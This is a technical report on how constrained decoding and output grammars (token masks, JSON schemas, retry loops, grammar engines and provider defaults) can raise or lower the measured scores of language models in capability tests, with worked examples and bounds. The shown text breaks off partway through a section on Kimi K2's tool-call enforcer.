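# How constrained decoding and output grammars change measured AI capability

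## What constrained decoding is and why it matters to a capability test

In constrained decoding, a language model generates text while software blocks, at every step, any piece of text that would break a stated rule. The rule might require valid JSON (a plain-text format in which programs exchange data), a whole number between 0 and 999, or one of two listed words. Engineers also call it structured or guided decoding, and vLLM, an open-source project for running language models on servers, uses all three names. Its main use is to let other programs read the model's output without failing on a missing bracket. According to *LLGuidance*, by Moskal, Nori and colleagues, Microsoft's Guidance library popularised the technique in 2023, and OpenAI brought it into the mainstream in August 2024 by building it into the interface it sells to developers.

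A capability test tries to measure what a model can do, usually by scoring the text it produces. In constrained decoding, software blocks some of the model's possible outputs, so the text depends on both the model and the software. Someone reading the score may not know that the software was used. To see what each contributes, we need to look at how a model produces text.

### Tokens, probabilities and the choice between them

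A language model reads and writes tokens, which are fixed strings of characters, often a word or part of one. A typical vocabulary has between 32,000 and 256,000 of them. Moskal and colleagues give the example `{"question":"THE ULTIMATE","answer":42}`, which the tokenizer for Meta's Llama models splits into 12 tokens. The word ULTIMATE takes three (`U`, `LT`, `IMATE`), while the single token `","` closes one quoted string, adds a comma and opens the next string. The blocking software is harder to write because token boundaries do not line up with those of JSON's grammar.

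Given the text so far, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. A separate routine then picks one token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to these probabilities. The chosen token is added to the text, and the cycle repeats until the routine picks a token that marks the end.

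The routine that picks each token can change a model's output substantially. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates this with the same model and the same prompt, "Once upon a time". Greedy decoding continues it with "there was a young girl who lived in a small village", and a loose form of sampling continues it with "the rivers ran backwards and the fish learned to fly". Constrained decoding also intervenes between the model's probabilities and the choice of a token.

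### One short answer, step by step

OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) uses a small JSON schema, a declaration of the fields a piece of JSON must have and the type of data in each. This one requires a single field, `value`, that holds a number, and forbids any others. Suppose a prompt asks a model for six times seven and the software enforces that schema. At each step, the software applies a mask, a list that marks every token in the vocabulary as allowed or blocked. The probabilities below are invented, and each row shows only a few tokens.

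| Text so far | Model's probabilities | Blocked by the mask | Probabilities after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | `The` 0.45, `{"` 0.30, code fence 0.15, `{` 0.10 | `The`, code fence | `{"` 0.75, `{` 0.25 |
| `{"` | `answer` 0.50, `value` 0.45, `val` 0.05 | `answer` | `value` 0.90, `val` 0.10 |
| `{"value":` | `42` 0.63, `"` 0.20, `forty` 0.10, `48` 0.07 | `"`, `forty` | `42` 0.90, `48` 0.10 |
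| `{"value":42` | `}` 0.80, `,` 0.15, `.` 0.05 | `,` | `}` 0.94, `.` 0.06 |

In the first row, the model's most probable opening is an ordinary English sentence. Another candidate is a code fence, the row of backticks that sets off code in formatted text. Neither can begin a JSON object, so the mask blocks both. The two remaining tokens had a combined probability of 0.40, and dividing each by 0.40 makes them add up to 1 again. In general, an allowed token v with original probability p(v) receives p(v)/Z, where Z is the total probability of all allowed tokens, and a blocked token receives zero. *XGrammar* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual method, which is to set the logits of blocked tokens to minus infinity before the softmax. The mask doesn't change the relative odds of the allowed tokens, so `{"` remains three times as likely as `{`.

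In the second row, the mask blocks the model's top-ranked field name, `answer`, and the model writes `value` instead. This affects every later probability, because the model computes each one from the text so far. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) argues that field names in general influence their contents because they come first, so any schema affects what the model writes in it.

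In the third row, the probability of 48, a wrong answer, rises from 0.07 to 0.10 because the mask does not check arithmetic. It removes anything that is not a number and shares the removed probability among all the numbers, right and wrong, in proportion to the probability each already had. OpenAI therefore warns developers that the values can still contain mistakes, and *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) limits its guarantees to what the decoder can emit, not which outputs the model makes most probable.

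In the last row, a comma would start a second field, which the schema doesn't allow. A decimal point is still allowed, since 42.5 is a number.

Under greedy decoding, the rescaling alone doesn't change the output, because it preserves the ranking of the allowed tokens. A mask changes the output only if it blocks the most probable token at some step.

### From a written rule to a mask

The rule must be written in a form that software can check against unfinished text. The simplest such form is a regular expression, a pattern such as "some digits, perhaps a point, perhaps more digits". In *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models*, Willard and Louf (2023) apply this pattern to a toy vocabulary of five tokens: `A`, `.`, `42`, `.2` and `1`. Their software converts the pattern into a finite-state machine, a diagram of positions and the permitted moves between them. At the starting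 position, only `A` is illegal. If the sampler picks `.2`, the number already has its one decimal point, so the mask then allows only `42` and `1`. If it picks `1` instead, every token except `A` stays legal. Because the diagram has a fixed number of positions, the software can work out the allowed tokens for each position in advance and look them up during generation.

Regular expressions cannot describe JSON in full, because JSON lets lists contain other lists to any depth and a finite-state machine cannot track an unlimited number of open brackets. A context-free grammar can describe this nesting because its rules may refer to one another and to themselves ("a list is an opening bracket, then values, then a closing bracket; a value may be a list"). To follow such a grammar, the software keeps a stack, a record of the rules it has entered but not finished, and uses it to decide which tokens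 may come next. Regular expressions and context-free grammars are both output grammars, formal descriptions of every string the model may produce.

Most people who use constrained decoding supply a JSON schema and let an engine translate it into a grammar, instead of writing the grammar themselves. This is called schema enforcement. In an example from Moskal and colleagues, a schema for a postal address becomes a rule that requires an opening brace, the word "street" in quotation marks, a colon, any string, a comma, and so on to the closing brace. vLLM's *Structured Outputs* lists the constraints its server accepts, including a fixed list of choices, a regular expression, a JSON schema and a full grammar. Its sample grammar describes a tiny version of the database language SQL.

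Outlines, XGrammar and Guidance are the engines most likely to appear in an evaluation's code. All three track where the text so far stands in the grammar, compute the mask, and pass it to the sampler. Outlines grew out of Willard and Louf's finite-state method. XGrammar uses a stack and checks most tokens before generation begins. Guidance arranges the vocabulary as a tree, so if no legal continuation starts with "a", it discards every token under "a" at once. Good engines add almost no delay, so a fast run may still have used constrained decoding.

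The engines, however, differ in which schemas they support. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) compared six engines and found that the best supported twice as many real-world schemas as the worst. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Structured outputs*, lists minimum and maximum values and string-length limits among the features the company's interface does not support. The same schema may therefore produce different masks, or none, depending on where an evaluator runs the model.

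Even an engine that enforces the grammar correctly guarantees only the form of a finished answer. If the model hits its length limit partway through, the output is incomplete. According to Anthropic, a safety refusal also takes precedence over the schema. Willison's *OpenAI structured outputs* quotes OpenAI's Ted Sanders, who says failures under enforced output are "rarer but more catastrophic" because a confused model can fall into a loop of technically valid text.

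### Format, validity and reasoning constraints

Constrained decoding always works by the same mechanism, but the rules it enforces vary considerably in how much they help the model. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, sort these rules into three types.

A format constraint fixes how an answer is written but not its content, like a paper form with a box marked "Answer" where anything may be written. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, the constraint required a JSON object whose answer field accepted any string.

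A validity constraint rules out answers that are known in advance to be impossible. For problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, Nguyen and colleagues allowed only those numbers. For a puzzle that asks for the last letters of four names, they allowed only strings of exactly four letters. A legality mask is a validity constraint that software recomputes from the current state of a task, for example to allow only the legal moves in a chess position.

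A reasoning constraint restricts the text the model writes before its answer. In the experiments, the constraint forced the model to begin its reasoning with "Let's think step by step".

One schema can impose more than one type of constraint. In the table above, the braces and the field name are a format constraint, while the requirement for a number is a validity constraint, which blocked `forty`. A grammar's effect also depends on how much of the output it covers. Anthropic applies its grammars only to the final reply and leaves the model's preliminary thinking unconstrained. If a grammar covers the whole output, the model has to do any reasoning inside a JSON field, and it can't write out its reasoning if the schema has no field for it.

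### Prompts and retry loops

Evaluators often describe a run as "constrained to JSON" when they only asked for JSON in the prompt. Such a request shifts the model's probabilities, but every token stays possible. According to vLLM, even a prompt with a worked example doesn't guarantee valid JSON. Requesting a format and enforcing it are easy to confuse because they are often done together. vLLM advises developers to describe the schema in the prompt as well as enforce it, and Anthropic automatically adds a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's text) explaining the expected format whenever its constrained decoding feature is on. An evaluator who turns that feature on therefore changes both the prompt and the constraint. Separating their effects requires two runs with the same prompt, expected format and scoring rule that differ only in whether the constraint is on.

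A list of legal options in the prompt also differs from a mask. The list gives the model information to reason about, but the model can still answer with something that is not on it. A mask adds nothing to the prompt. In one of vLLM's examples, the prompt reads "Classify this sentiment: vLLM is wonderful!" and the two permitted words, "positive" and "negative", are in a separate field of the request, so someone who checked only the prompt would not see them. The prompt and the mask can even contradict each other. Nguyen and colleagues ran a test on film reviews in which the prompt asked for "Positive" or "Negative" while the mask blocked both words and allowed only substitutes such as "Good" or "Disappointing".

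A retry loop is a program that rejects an invalid output and asks the model again. Both methods can end in a valid answer, but they do not favour the same answers. Suppose half of a model's answers open with a digit and half with a letter, and that nine in ten of the digit answers turn out valid against one in ten of the letter answers. A loop that repeats the same request until something valid appears will return a digit answer 90% of the time. A mask leaves the opening at fifty-fifty, since either start could still lead to a valid answer, and then steers the letter answers to a valid ending that the model would seldom have reached unaided. (Software can also reject and redraw a single token at a time. Moskal and colleagues describe this variant, which is equivalent to a mask.)

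Retries also leave evidence. A retry loop uses extra attempts, may feed an error message back to the model, and produces rejected outputs that can be counted. OpenAI's current developer guide, *Structured Outputs*, lists avoiding this process as a benefit, with "No need to validate or retry incorrectly formatted responses". This is convenient for a product, but it means that a test's logs don't contain the invalid-output rate, the share of outputs that would have broken the rule without the constraint.

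### The hidden boost, and the opposite

A hidden boost is a score gain that comes from an undisclosed constraint but that readers credit to the model. Suppose an evaluator runs one model on an arithmetic test with a mask that allows only numbers, runs a second model without it, and publishes the two scores side by side without mentioning the mask. Some of the second model's failures are answers like "forty-two", which the scoring program cannot read. If the first model scores higher, readers will conclude that it is better at arithmetic, though the mask may account for some or all of the gap. This can happen by accident, because the setting can be in a configuration file that the person who writes up the results never opens. The gain may also be deserved, since "forty-two" can be the right answer in the wrong format, and a format constraint may bring the score closer to the model's real ability.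 But readers who do not know about the constraint cannot judge whether it did.

Constrained decoding can also lower a model's score. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes how an active JSON grammar can block the tags a model uses to call a tool, such as a search engine. The model then cannot call the tool at all, however well it would have used it. Nguyen and colleagues describe a smaller loss, which occurs when the scorer would accept JSON inside a code fence but the grammar has no rule for the fence. The mask then blocks answers that would have counted as correct. A test with such a loss understates the model's capability, which is more dangerous than overstating it if the purpose is to find out whether the model can do harm.

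Someone who runs a capability test, or has to judge one, needs answers to these questions:

- How far could the constraint have moved the score, and in which direction?
- Which constraints were already at work in the provider's interface, in the engine, or in the harness, the software around the model that builds prompts, runs actions and scores results?
- How much of any change comes from the required format, and how much from limits on what the answer can be?
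- If a program computes the legal moves or the legal code at each step, whose knowledge does the score measure?
- Does that program count as outside help in a test that forbids tools?
- Could the constraint have concealed a dangerous ability, or manufactured the appearance of one?
- What would a report have to disclose for someone else to repeat the run?
- Can a constrained score show that a model has crossed a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a developer or a law requires extra safeguards?

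## How much a constraint can change a score

A mask can raise a score by at most the share of unconstrained outputs that are invalid, as long as the scorer already marks those outputs wrong and nothing else about the run changes. If 15% of a model's unconstrained outputs are invalid, the mask can add at most 15 percentage points. This limit follows from a formula for the probability of a whole answer under a mask.

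### The formula

At each step, the mask divides the probability of every allowed token by Z, the total probability of all the allowed tokens. An answer of several tokens goes through this division once per token, so Nguyen and colleagues multiply the steps together. Let P(y) be the probability that the unconstrained model writes the answer y. If y satisfies the rule, its probability under the mask is

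P′(y) = P(y) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ)

Here n is the number of tokens in y, and each Z is the allowed total at that step, given the earlier tokens of y. An answer that breaks the rule gets probability zero.

No Z is greater than 1, so the division can't make a valid answer, including the correct one, less likely. The mask raises the correct answer's probability if, at any step of that answer, it blocks a token the model might have chosen. Otherwise the probability stays the same.

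In the six-times-seven example, the mask raises the chance of the exact output `{"value":42}` from about 7% to 57%. The model's probabilities for the four steps towards that output were 0.30, 0.45, 0.63 and 0.80, which multiply to 0.068. This assumes that the token closing the field name, which the table left out, was certain. The total probabilities of the allowed tokens at those steps were 0.40, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.85, which multiply to 0.119, and dividing 0.068 by 0.119 gives 0.57. The model's arithmetic is no better, since 42 is still nine times as likely as 48.

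The result depends on the two runs sharing the same prompt, expected output format and reasoning before the answer. The rule must also allow the correct answer, and at least one allowed token must have a positive probability at every step. Nguyen and colleagues count a right answer in the wrong format as wrong.

Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, derive the same formula and warn that, because the divisor differs between valid answers, masking can raise the probability of a wrong answer more than that of the right one. They call the accumulated distortion a "projection tax" and measure it at each step as log(1/Z), which is large when the model gives little probability to the tokens the mask allows. In their example, a model must solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and reply in JSON with a single answer field. Under the mask, it answers 27, the value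 of 2x − 1, instead of 14, the value of x.

The two papers disagree mainly about the baseline. Suppose the unconstrained model would have replied "The answer is 14." Nguyen and colleagues count that reply as a failure because it isn't JSON, so the mask can't lower the score on that question. If only the number is scored, the reply counts as a success, and the mask has blocked a correct reply.

### A bound from the invalid-output rate

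Using the formula directly requires the model's token probabilities at every step, but a cruder bound can be calculated from only a count of invalid outputs. This bound is original to this report, though it can be derived from the formula in a few lines.

Let q be the invalid-output rate. Without the mask, the valid outputs have a total probability of 1 − q. With it, they have a total probability of 1, because the model can produce nothing else. No valid output loses probability, so the gains of all the valid outputs add up to exactly q. The correct outputs are among the valid ones, and their share of these gains lies somewhere between nothing and all of it:

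accuracy without the mask ≤ accuracy with the mask ≤ accuracy without the mask + q

The bound applies to each question with its own q, and therefore to the average over a test. If some constrained outputs hit the length limit before they finish, the gains add up to less than q, so the upper limit still holds. If the mask covers the model's reasoning as well as its answer, the same argument applies to the whole text, provided the scorer rejects any text that breaks the rule.

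With sampling, the bound applies to expected accuracy, and a measured score also varies by chance. On a test of 200 questions with accuracy near 50%, the standard error can be as high as 3.5 points, so a small difference between two sampled runs may be due to chance rather than the mask.

### Greedy decoding

Greedy decoding removes this noise, so a mask can change the results only for questions whose unmasked outputs are invalid. The mask changes a greedy output only by blocking the most probable token, so an output that is valid from start to finish stays the same. *CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) includes this property in its definition of a sound constrained decoder. An evaluator can therefore run the test once without the mask and treat the scores for questions with valid outputs as final.

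Their results allow a rough check of the bound. They ran nine models with greedy decoding on GSM-Symbolic, a set of word problems in which variables replace the numbers and the answer is a formula. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model trained for mathematics, got 27% right when it answered without reasoning first, and 89% of its formulas were syntactically valid. Correcting the syntax of the other 11% could add at most 11 points, and the constraint added 2. When the model reasoned first, it got 29% right and 82% of its formulas were valid. Constraining only the formulas raised its score to 38%, a gain of 9 points out of a possible 18.

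All nine models stayed under their ceilings in both set-ups. But when answering without reasoning, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored a point lower with the constraint than without it, which should be impossible under the bound. Either its two runs differed in something besides the constraint, or the grammar excluded an answer that the scorer accepted.

### A worked example

A hypothetical test has 200 tasks, each of which asks for an answer in JSON. The evaluator uses greedy decoding and marks every invalid output wrong. Without a mask, the model gets 104 tasks right (52%), gives valid but wrong answers to 66, and produces invalid outputs for 30 (15%). Even if a mask turned all 30 invalid outputs into correct answers, the score could only reach 134 out of 200, or 67%.

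The evaluator then turns the mask on and repeats the run.

| | Without the mask | With the mask |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 104 (52%) | 122 (61%) |
| Valid but wrong | 66 (33%) | 78 (39%) |
| Invalid | 30 (15%) | 0 |

With the mask, the model passes 18 of the 30 tasks it had failed and gives well-formed but wrong answers to the other 12. Its score rises by 9 points out of a possible 15, which would matter for a capability threshold set at 60%.

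The evaluator could have estimated this figure in advance. The model was right on 104 of the 170 tasks where it kept to the format, or 61%. If the 30 tasks with invalid outputs were no harder than the rest, it would get about 18 of them right. In a real test they may well be harder, since a model that can't solve a problem may also fail to keep to the format. The estimate would then be too high, but the ceiling would still hold.

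### Long tasks

In a task with many steps, a low error rate per step can make most runs fail. Suppose a model plays chess, each game takes 40 of its moves, and one illegal move forfeits the game. If 2% of its moves are illegal and the errors are independent, the probability that it completes a game without an illegal move is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 0.45, so it forfeits about 55% of its games.

The upper bound should use the 55% of games that contain an illegal move, because each game is scored as a whole. A mask that blocks illegal moves could therefore raise the share of games won by up to 55 percentage points, even though 98% of the model's moves are legal. At the same 2% error rate per step, 98% of 200-step runs would fail, and 200 steps is a plausible length for a software task.

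| Illegal moves | Spoiled games of 40 moves |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4% |
| 2% | 55% |
| 5% | 87% |

Real errors tend to cluster, for example in cramped positions or late in a game when the model no longer tracks the board correctly. More games are therefore free of errors than these figures suggest, so counting spoiled games directly is safer than calculating their number from a per-move error rate.

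### Masks and retries give different scores

The same bound applies to a retry loop that repeats the same request. But retries and masks make different valid answers more likely, so they can produce very different scores from the same model. Suppose an answer begins with token A (probability 0.6) or token B (0.4). The model continues validly only 10% of the time after A, but always after B. For simplicity, suppose also that only one valid string begins with each token.

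| | Unconstrained | With retries | With a token mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid A-string | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| Valid B-string | 0.40 | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| Invalid | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |

The unconstrained model starts with A with probability 0.6 and then completes the valid A-string with probability 0.1, so it writes that string with probability 0.06. It writes some valid string with probability 0.46. Retrying until the output is valid doesn't change the relative probabilities of the valid strings, so the A-string's probability becomes 0.06/0.46, or about 0.13. With a mask, the A-string's probability is 0.6, because the mask allows both first tokens and, after A, forces the only valid continuation.

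If the A-string is the right answer, accuracy is 6% without a constraint, 13% with retries and 60% with a mask. If the B-string is right, accuracy is 40% without a constraint, 87% with retries and still 40% with a mask. None of these gains exceeds the 54-point limit. A report that mentions only "invalid outputs handled" omits whether retries or a mask was used, a choice that changes accuracy by 47 points in both cases.

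Retries preserve the model's relative preferences among valid answers, but they take about two attempts per answer here, and would take about 100 if only 1% of outputs were valid. Under greedy decoding, retries don't work unless the request changes, because the same prompt produces the same invalid output.

In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) show the distortion with a real model. They asked Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, for a string of 0s and 1s that ends in 1, which it produces about 90% of the time when unconstrained. They then enforced a grammar that accepts only five-digit strings and in which the only string beginning with 0 is 00000. With this grammar, just 30% of outputs ended in 1. The model was about equally likely to begin with either digit, and after a 0 the grammar forced it to complete 00000, which it would almost never have written unconstrained.

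The size of the distortion depends on how much the allowed tokens differ in their chance of leading to a valid ending. If the answer is a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, every allowed token is a complete answer, so masking gives the same probabilities as retrying until the answer is valid. Alpay and Senturk (2026) prove in *Attention Meets Reachability* that two grammars that accept the same strings produce the same masks at every step, so rewriting a grammar without changing which strings it accepts can change the speed of a run but not its score.

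### Grammar-aligned decoding

Grammar-aligned decoding is meant to give the same probabilities as retrying while discarding fewer outputs. The exact method multiplies each token's probability by the chance that the unconstrained model would go on to finish validly, which Park and colleagues call the expected future grammaticality. In the example above, this chance is 0.1 for A and 1 for B, so the weights are 0.06 and 0.40, which rescale to 0.13 and 0.87, as in the retry loop. An ordinary mask is equivalent to rounding every such chance above zero up to 1.

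Computing the chance exactly would mean adding up the probabilities of every possible continuation, which is impractical for a language model. Park and colleagues therefore estimate it from earlier samples. Their algorithm, ASAp, starts as an ordinary mask and records how much probability the mask blocked along each path it has taken. One visit to A shows that 90% of what follows is invalid, so ASAp lowers its estimate for A from 1 to 0.1 and from then on chooses A 13% of the time.

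Closer alignment with the model's distribution can raise or lower the number of correct answers. Park and colleagues drew 2,000 samples per problem from Mistral-7B on short programming puzzles. On one puzzle, ASAp produced 1,588 correct programs and ordinary masking produced 12. On another, where ASAp was slow to converge, it produced 69 and masking produced 363. Over the whole set, the two methods solved nearly the same puzzles.

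Speed has been the main obstacle to wider use. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) points out that ASAp must encounter each invalid output before it can avoid it, so it becomes about as slow as retrying when many different errors are possible. In *The Parser Already Knows* (2026), Özgü, Wu and colleagues instead train a small model in advance on 1,000 unconstrained outputs per grammar. It predicts from the current position in the grammar whether the output will end validly. On a standard measure of divergence, their correction brought the probabilities four to five times closer to the target than an ordinary mask did, and it took at most 25% longer. They measured fidelity to the model's own distribution, which is not the same as test accuracy. *GrammarRL* (2026) trains the language model itself to do well under the mask, but an evaluator who did this would be testing a different model.

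The common engines still apply the ordinary mask, so a reader should assume a constrained score includes the distortion unless the report names one of these corrections.

### When the bound fails

The bound assumes that the scorer rejects everything the mask would block, but many scorers are more lenient. Suppose the scorer in the 200-task example had accepted JSON inside a code fence, and 10 of the 30 invalid outputs were correct answers in that form. The unconstrained score would then be 114, or 57%. The mask would still change all 30 invalid outputs and no others, so the constrained score could still be anywhere from 104 to 134. Relative to the new baseline, that is a loss of up to 10 tasks or a gain of up to 20. In general, if a share s of all outputs is invalid but scored as correct, the mask can lower accuracy by up to s and raise it by up to q − s.

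A constraint can lower a score substantially. Reddy and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-14B on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and graded only whether the answer was right. The model scored 70.8% with a prompt that described the JSON schema, and 47.6% with the same prompt and a mask.

A grammar that excludes correct answers does the same kind of damage. If the schema allows only whole numbers and the correct answer is 12.5, the formula gives it a probability of zero. An evaluator can guard against this by checking that the grammar accepts every reference answer in every form the scorer accepts.

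The bound no longer applies if the prompt changes, because a new prompt can alter valid and invalid outputs alike. In the MATH500 test, adding the schema description to the prompt lowered the score from 76.0% to 70.8% before any mask was applied. The bound can also help detect such changes. GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems, 1,319 of them in the test set. Reddy and colleagues report that the same model scored 91.1% on it when only the prompt asked for the format and 86.4% with a mask. The scorer in this test required valid JSON, and under such strict scoring a mask alone cannot lower the score. The gap is also too large to be chance, so either the two runs must have differed in some other way or the grammar must have excluded answers that the scorer accepted.

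If a grammar leaves no room for reasoning, the bound still holds but is uninformative. Suppose the schema accepts only "yes" or "no", and the model normally works through a problem before it answers. Almost every unconstrained output then breaks the schema, so q is close to 100% and the bound allows almost any score.

Banerjee and colleagues prove that a language model cannot solve some problems when a grammar restricts it to a finite list of answers. The model performs a fixed number of layers of computation for each token, so it can carry out a long calculation only by writing many tokens. The longest answer on the list limits the number of tokens, however large the problem is. The model can then solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which circuits of a fixed depth can solve. Deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links is believed to lie outside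 that class. If it does, no model restricted to an immediate yes or no can answer correctly for every network.

They also prove a converse: if the grammar accepts reasoning followed by an answer, a suitably built model can carry out any calculation with a manageable number of steps, writing one token per step. The loss therefore comes from the lack of room to reason, not from masking itself. This is consistent with the theorem of Nguyen and colleagues, which holds the reasoning fixed and covers only the effect on the answer that follows.

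The result concerns problems of unlimited size, so it can't be used to predict how many points a model will lose on a particular benchmark. It also doesn't cover grammars with infinitely many valid strings, such as a JSON schema with a free-text field, or models that finish reasoning before the mask is applied. In one practical test, Reddy and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-14B's score on MATH500 from 47.6% to 58.6% by letting it write an unconstrained draft first and applying the mask only to the final answer.

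## Finding the constraints already present in an evaluation

The invalid-output rate shows how much a mask could add to a score only if the rate was measured without a mask. Before measuring anything, an evaluator therefore has to find out which constraints are already on. Constraints can enter at four layers of software, and different people can inspect each layer.

| Layer | What to look for | Who can see it |
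|---|---|---|
| Provider's interface | Schemas, `strict` settings and forced tool choices in each request | Anyone with the raw requests and responses, except for steps the provider runs privately |
| Serving engine | Version, launch command, grammar engine, tool-call parser | Whoever runs the server |
| Harness | Answer extraction, stop rules, retries, repair of malformed output | Anyone with the code |
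| Task environment | Lists of available actions, error messages, substituted actions | Anyone with the code, and partly anyone with full transcripts |

At each layer, the software may mask tokens, check finished outputs, or do neither.

### The provider's interface

The raw requests are a better starting point than the harness's configuration file, because client libraries add their own settings. Tool calls deserve the most attention, since one agent task may involve hundreds of them. A tool call is structured text, usually JSON, that the model outputs to trigger an action in the surrounding software, such as running a search.

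OpenAI's Chat Completions and Responses interfaces have different defaults for enforcing tool schemas. In Chat Completions, the model follows a tool's schema on a best-effort basis unless the developer sets `strict: true`. In Responses, if the developer leaves `strict` out, the server tries to convert the schema into a form it can enforce. If the conversion succeeds, the server applies a mask; otherwise, it falls back to best effort and marks the tool `strict: false` in its response. GPT-6 Astra accepts tool calls only through Responses, so an evaluator who leaves `strict` out will run that model with masked tool calls whenever the schema converts.

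Anthropic has the opposite default. Its *Strict tool use* describes a mask that developers must request for each tool. Without it, Claude might send the text "2" where the tool expects the number 2, or omit a required field. A harness that leaves `strict` unset for both companies' models may therefore compare a masked GPT-6 Astra with an unmasked Claude. If the harness counts malformed calls as failed steps, Claude can lose points for errors that the mask prevents GPT-6 Astra from making.

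| Output | Default | How to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls, OpenAI Responses | Mask if the schema converts, otherwise best effort | `strict: false` turns the mask off |
| Tool calls, OpenAI Chat Completions | Best effort | `strict: true` turns a mask on |
| Tool calls, Anthropic | Best effort | `strict: true` on each tool turns a mask on |
| Final reply, OpenAI and Anthropic | Free text | A JSON schema in the request turns a mask on |

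Even OpenAI's best-effort calls are partly constrained, because JSON mode, which ensures valid JSON but no particular fields, is always on during function calling. One run can also mix strict and non-strict tools. Anthropic allows at most 20 strict tools per request, and its ready-made toolsets for operating a computer or a browser don't support the strict setting.

Two other OpenAI settings are easy to miss. A custom tool can carry its own grammar, which OpenAI enforces with the LLGuidance engine. The `tool_choice` setting can force the model to call a tool, or a specific tool, which determines the result of any test of whether the model decides to use one.

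Support for schemas can vary widely within one interface. In early 2025, Geng and colleagues found that Google's interface for Gemini accepted 86% of the schemas in a collection of function calls, 8% of those in an easy collection from GitHub, and under 1% in each of six other collections. Google has released new models since, so the current interface would need its own test.

Readers can't tell from a model's name alone which interface an evaluator used. Cloud companies resell access to other firms' models, and AWS's *Structured output* describes optional schema enforcement for Claude and for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

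### The serving engine

An evaluator who runs an open-weight model on their own server can read its launch command. A typical one, in vLLM's *Kimi K2.7 Code*, includes `--tool-call-parser kimi_k2` and `--enable-auto-tool-choice`. SGLang, another open-source engine, recommends the same parser setting in *Kimi K2.5*. A parser turns text the model has already written into a structured call. It can reject or misread a call, but it doesn't block tokens, so the parser flag is not evidence of a mask.

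Both engines can also mask tokens in tool calls. MLC's *XGrammar-2* (2026) describes structural tags, each of which can combine rules for the model's reasoning, the markers around a tool call and the JSON schema for its arguments. XGrammar ships with tags for DeepSeek V4, Qwen 3.6 and other common models, and vLLM, SGLang and TensorRT-LLM have integrated the feature. A server with this feature may not apply a tag to every request, so the evaluator still has to check the requests and the settings for the version in use.

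The grammar engine may change during a run. Before version 1, vLLM used XGrammar by default and switched to Outlines when it detected that XGrammar could not handle a request. Two questions in the same benchmark could therefore go through engines that interpret schemas differently.

### One schema, different constraints

Suppose an evaluator gives AIME problems to an OpenAI model and to Claude, using a schema that requires the answer to be a whole number from 0 to 999. OpenAI supports both limits, so its mask enforces a validity constraint. Anthropic's interface returns an error if the schema includes them. Most of Anthropic's client libraries avoid the error by moving the limits into the field's description, and some then check the finished answer against the original schema. Claude gets the range as an instruction but can still answer 1,200. The evaluator has therefore used the same schema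 to test the OpenAI model with a validity constraint and Claude with a format constraint and a hint.

Field order can matter more. OpenAI's models fill in fields in the order the schema lists them, but Anthropic's interface puts all required fields before optional ones. If a schema lists an optional `reasoning` field and then a required `answer` field, Claude has to answer before it writes the reasoning. Making both fields required restores the order, although Anthropic warns that a field requesting step-by-step reasoning may trigger a refusal.

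A third difference can make a task impossible. If an evaluator declares a field as a dictionary without listing its keys, Anthropic's Python and TypeScript libraries send it as an object with no permitted keys, so Claude can return only `{}` for that field. If a benchmark expects, say, a mapping from suspects to alibis, Claude would score zero on that field, and the evaluator could not tell from the score that the schema was the cause.

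*JSONSchemaBench* shows that open-source engines disagree just as widely. Besides about 10,000 real-world schemas, Geng and colleagues used the official JSON Schema test suite, which covers 45 categories of features and pairs each schema with valid and invalid examples. They tested each engine on these examples, calling it over-constrained if it blocked a valid one and under-constrained if it permitted an invalid one. The table gives the number of categories in which each failure occurred at least once.

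| Engine | Refused a schema | Over-constrained | Under-constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 25 | 7 | 1 |
| Llamacpp | 37 | 18 | 7 |
| Outlines | 42 | 16 | 8 |
| XGrammar | 3 | 5 | 38 |

When Guidance can't handle a rule in a schema, it usually rejects the schema and returns an error. XGrammar usually accepts the schema but leaves part of it unenforced, so the run proceeds and the evaluator may believe a constraint was applied when it wasn't. Over-constraint is the most harmful failure for a capability test because the engine may block the correct answer.

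The effect also appears on real-world schemas. In the GitHub collection that Geng and colleagues labelled hard, XGrammar accepted 69% of the schemas but produced compliant outputs for only 28% of the collection. Guidance accepted 60% and produced compliant outputs for 41%. OpenAI accepted just 9% and produced compliant outputs for all of those. The results are for early-2025 versions, and the commercial services ran different models from the open engines, so they are better evidence of how engines fail than of which one is best today.

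Scores can vary with the engine too. Llama-3.1-8B scored 80.1% on GSM8K without a mask, 81.6% with Outlines and 83.8% with Guidance, though chance could explain part of this small spread. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) ran three small models under one schema on both vLLM and SGLang. The two Qwen models scored about the same on both engines, but SmolLM2-1.7B did not. SGLang also needed a compatibility patch before the comparison would run. An inventory should therefore record the engine's name, version and any patches.

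### Kimi K2 on different hosts

Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, provides the clearest public case of a host enforcing tool-call schemas. Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), describes a constrained decoding module named the enforcer. Once the model writes the special marker that opens a tool call, the enforcer permits only tokens that fit Moonshot's template for tool calls and arguments that match the declared schema. Moonshot built it because the model sometimes wrote unexpected tokens that made a call unreadable.

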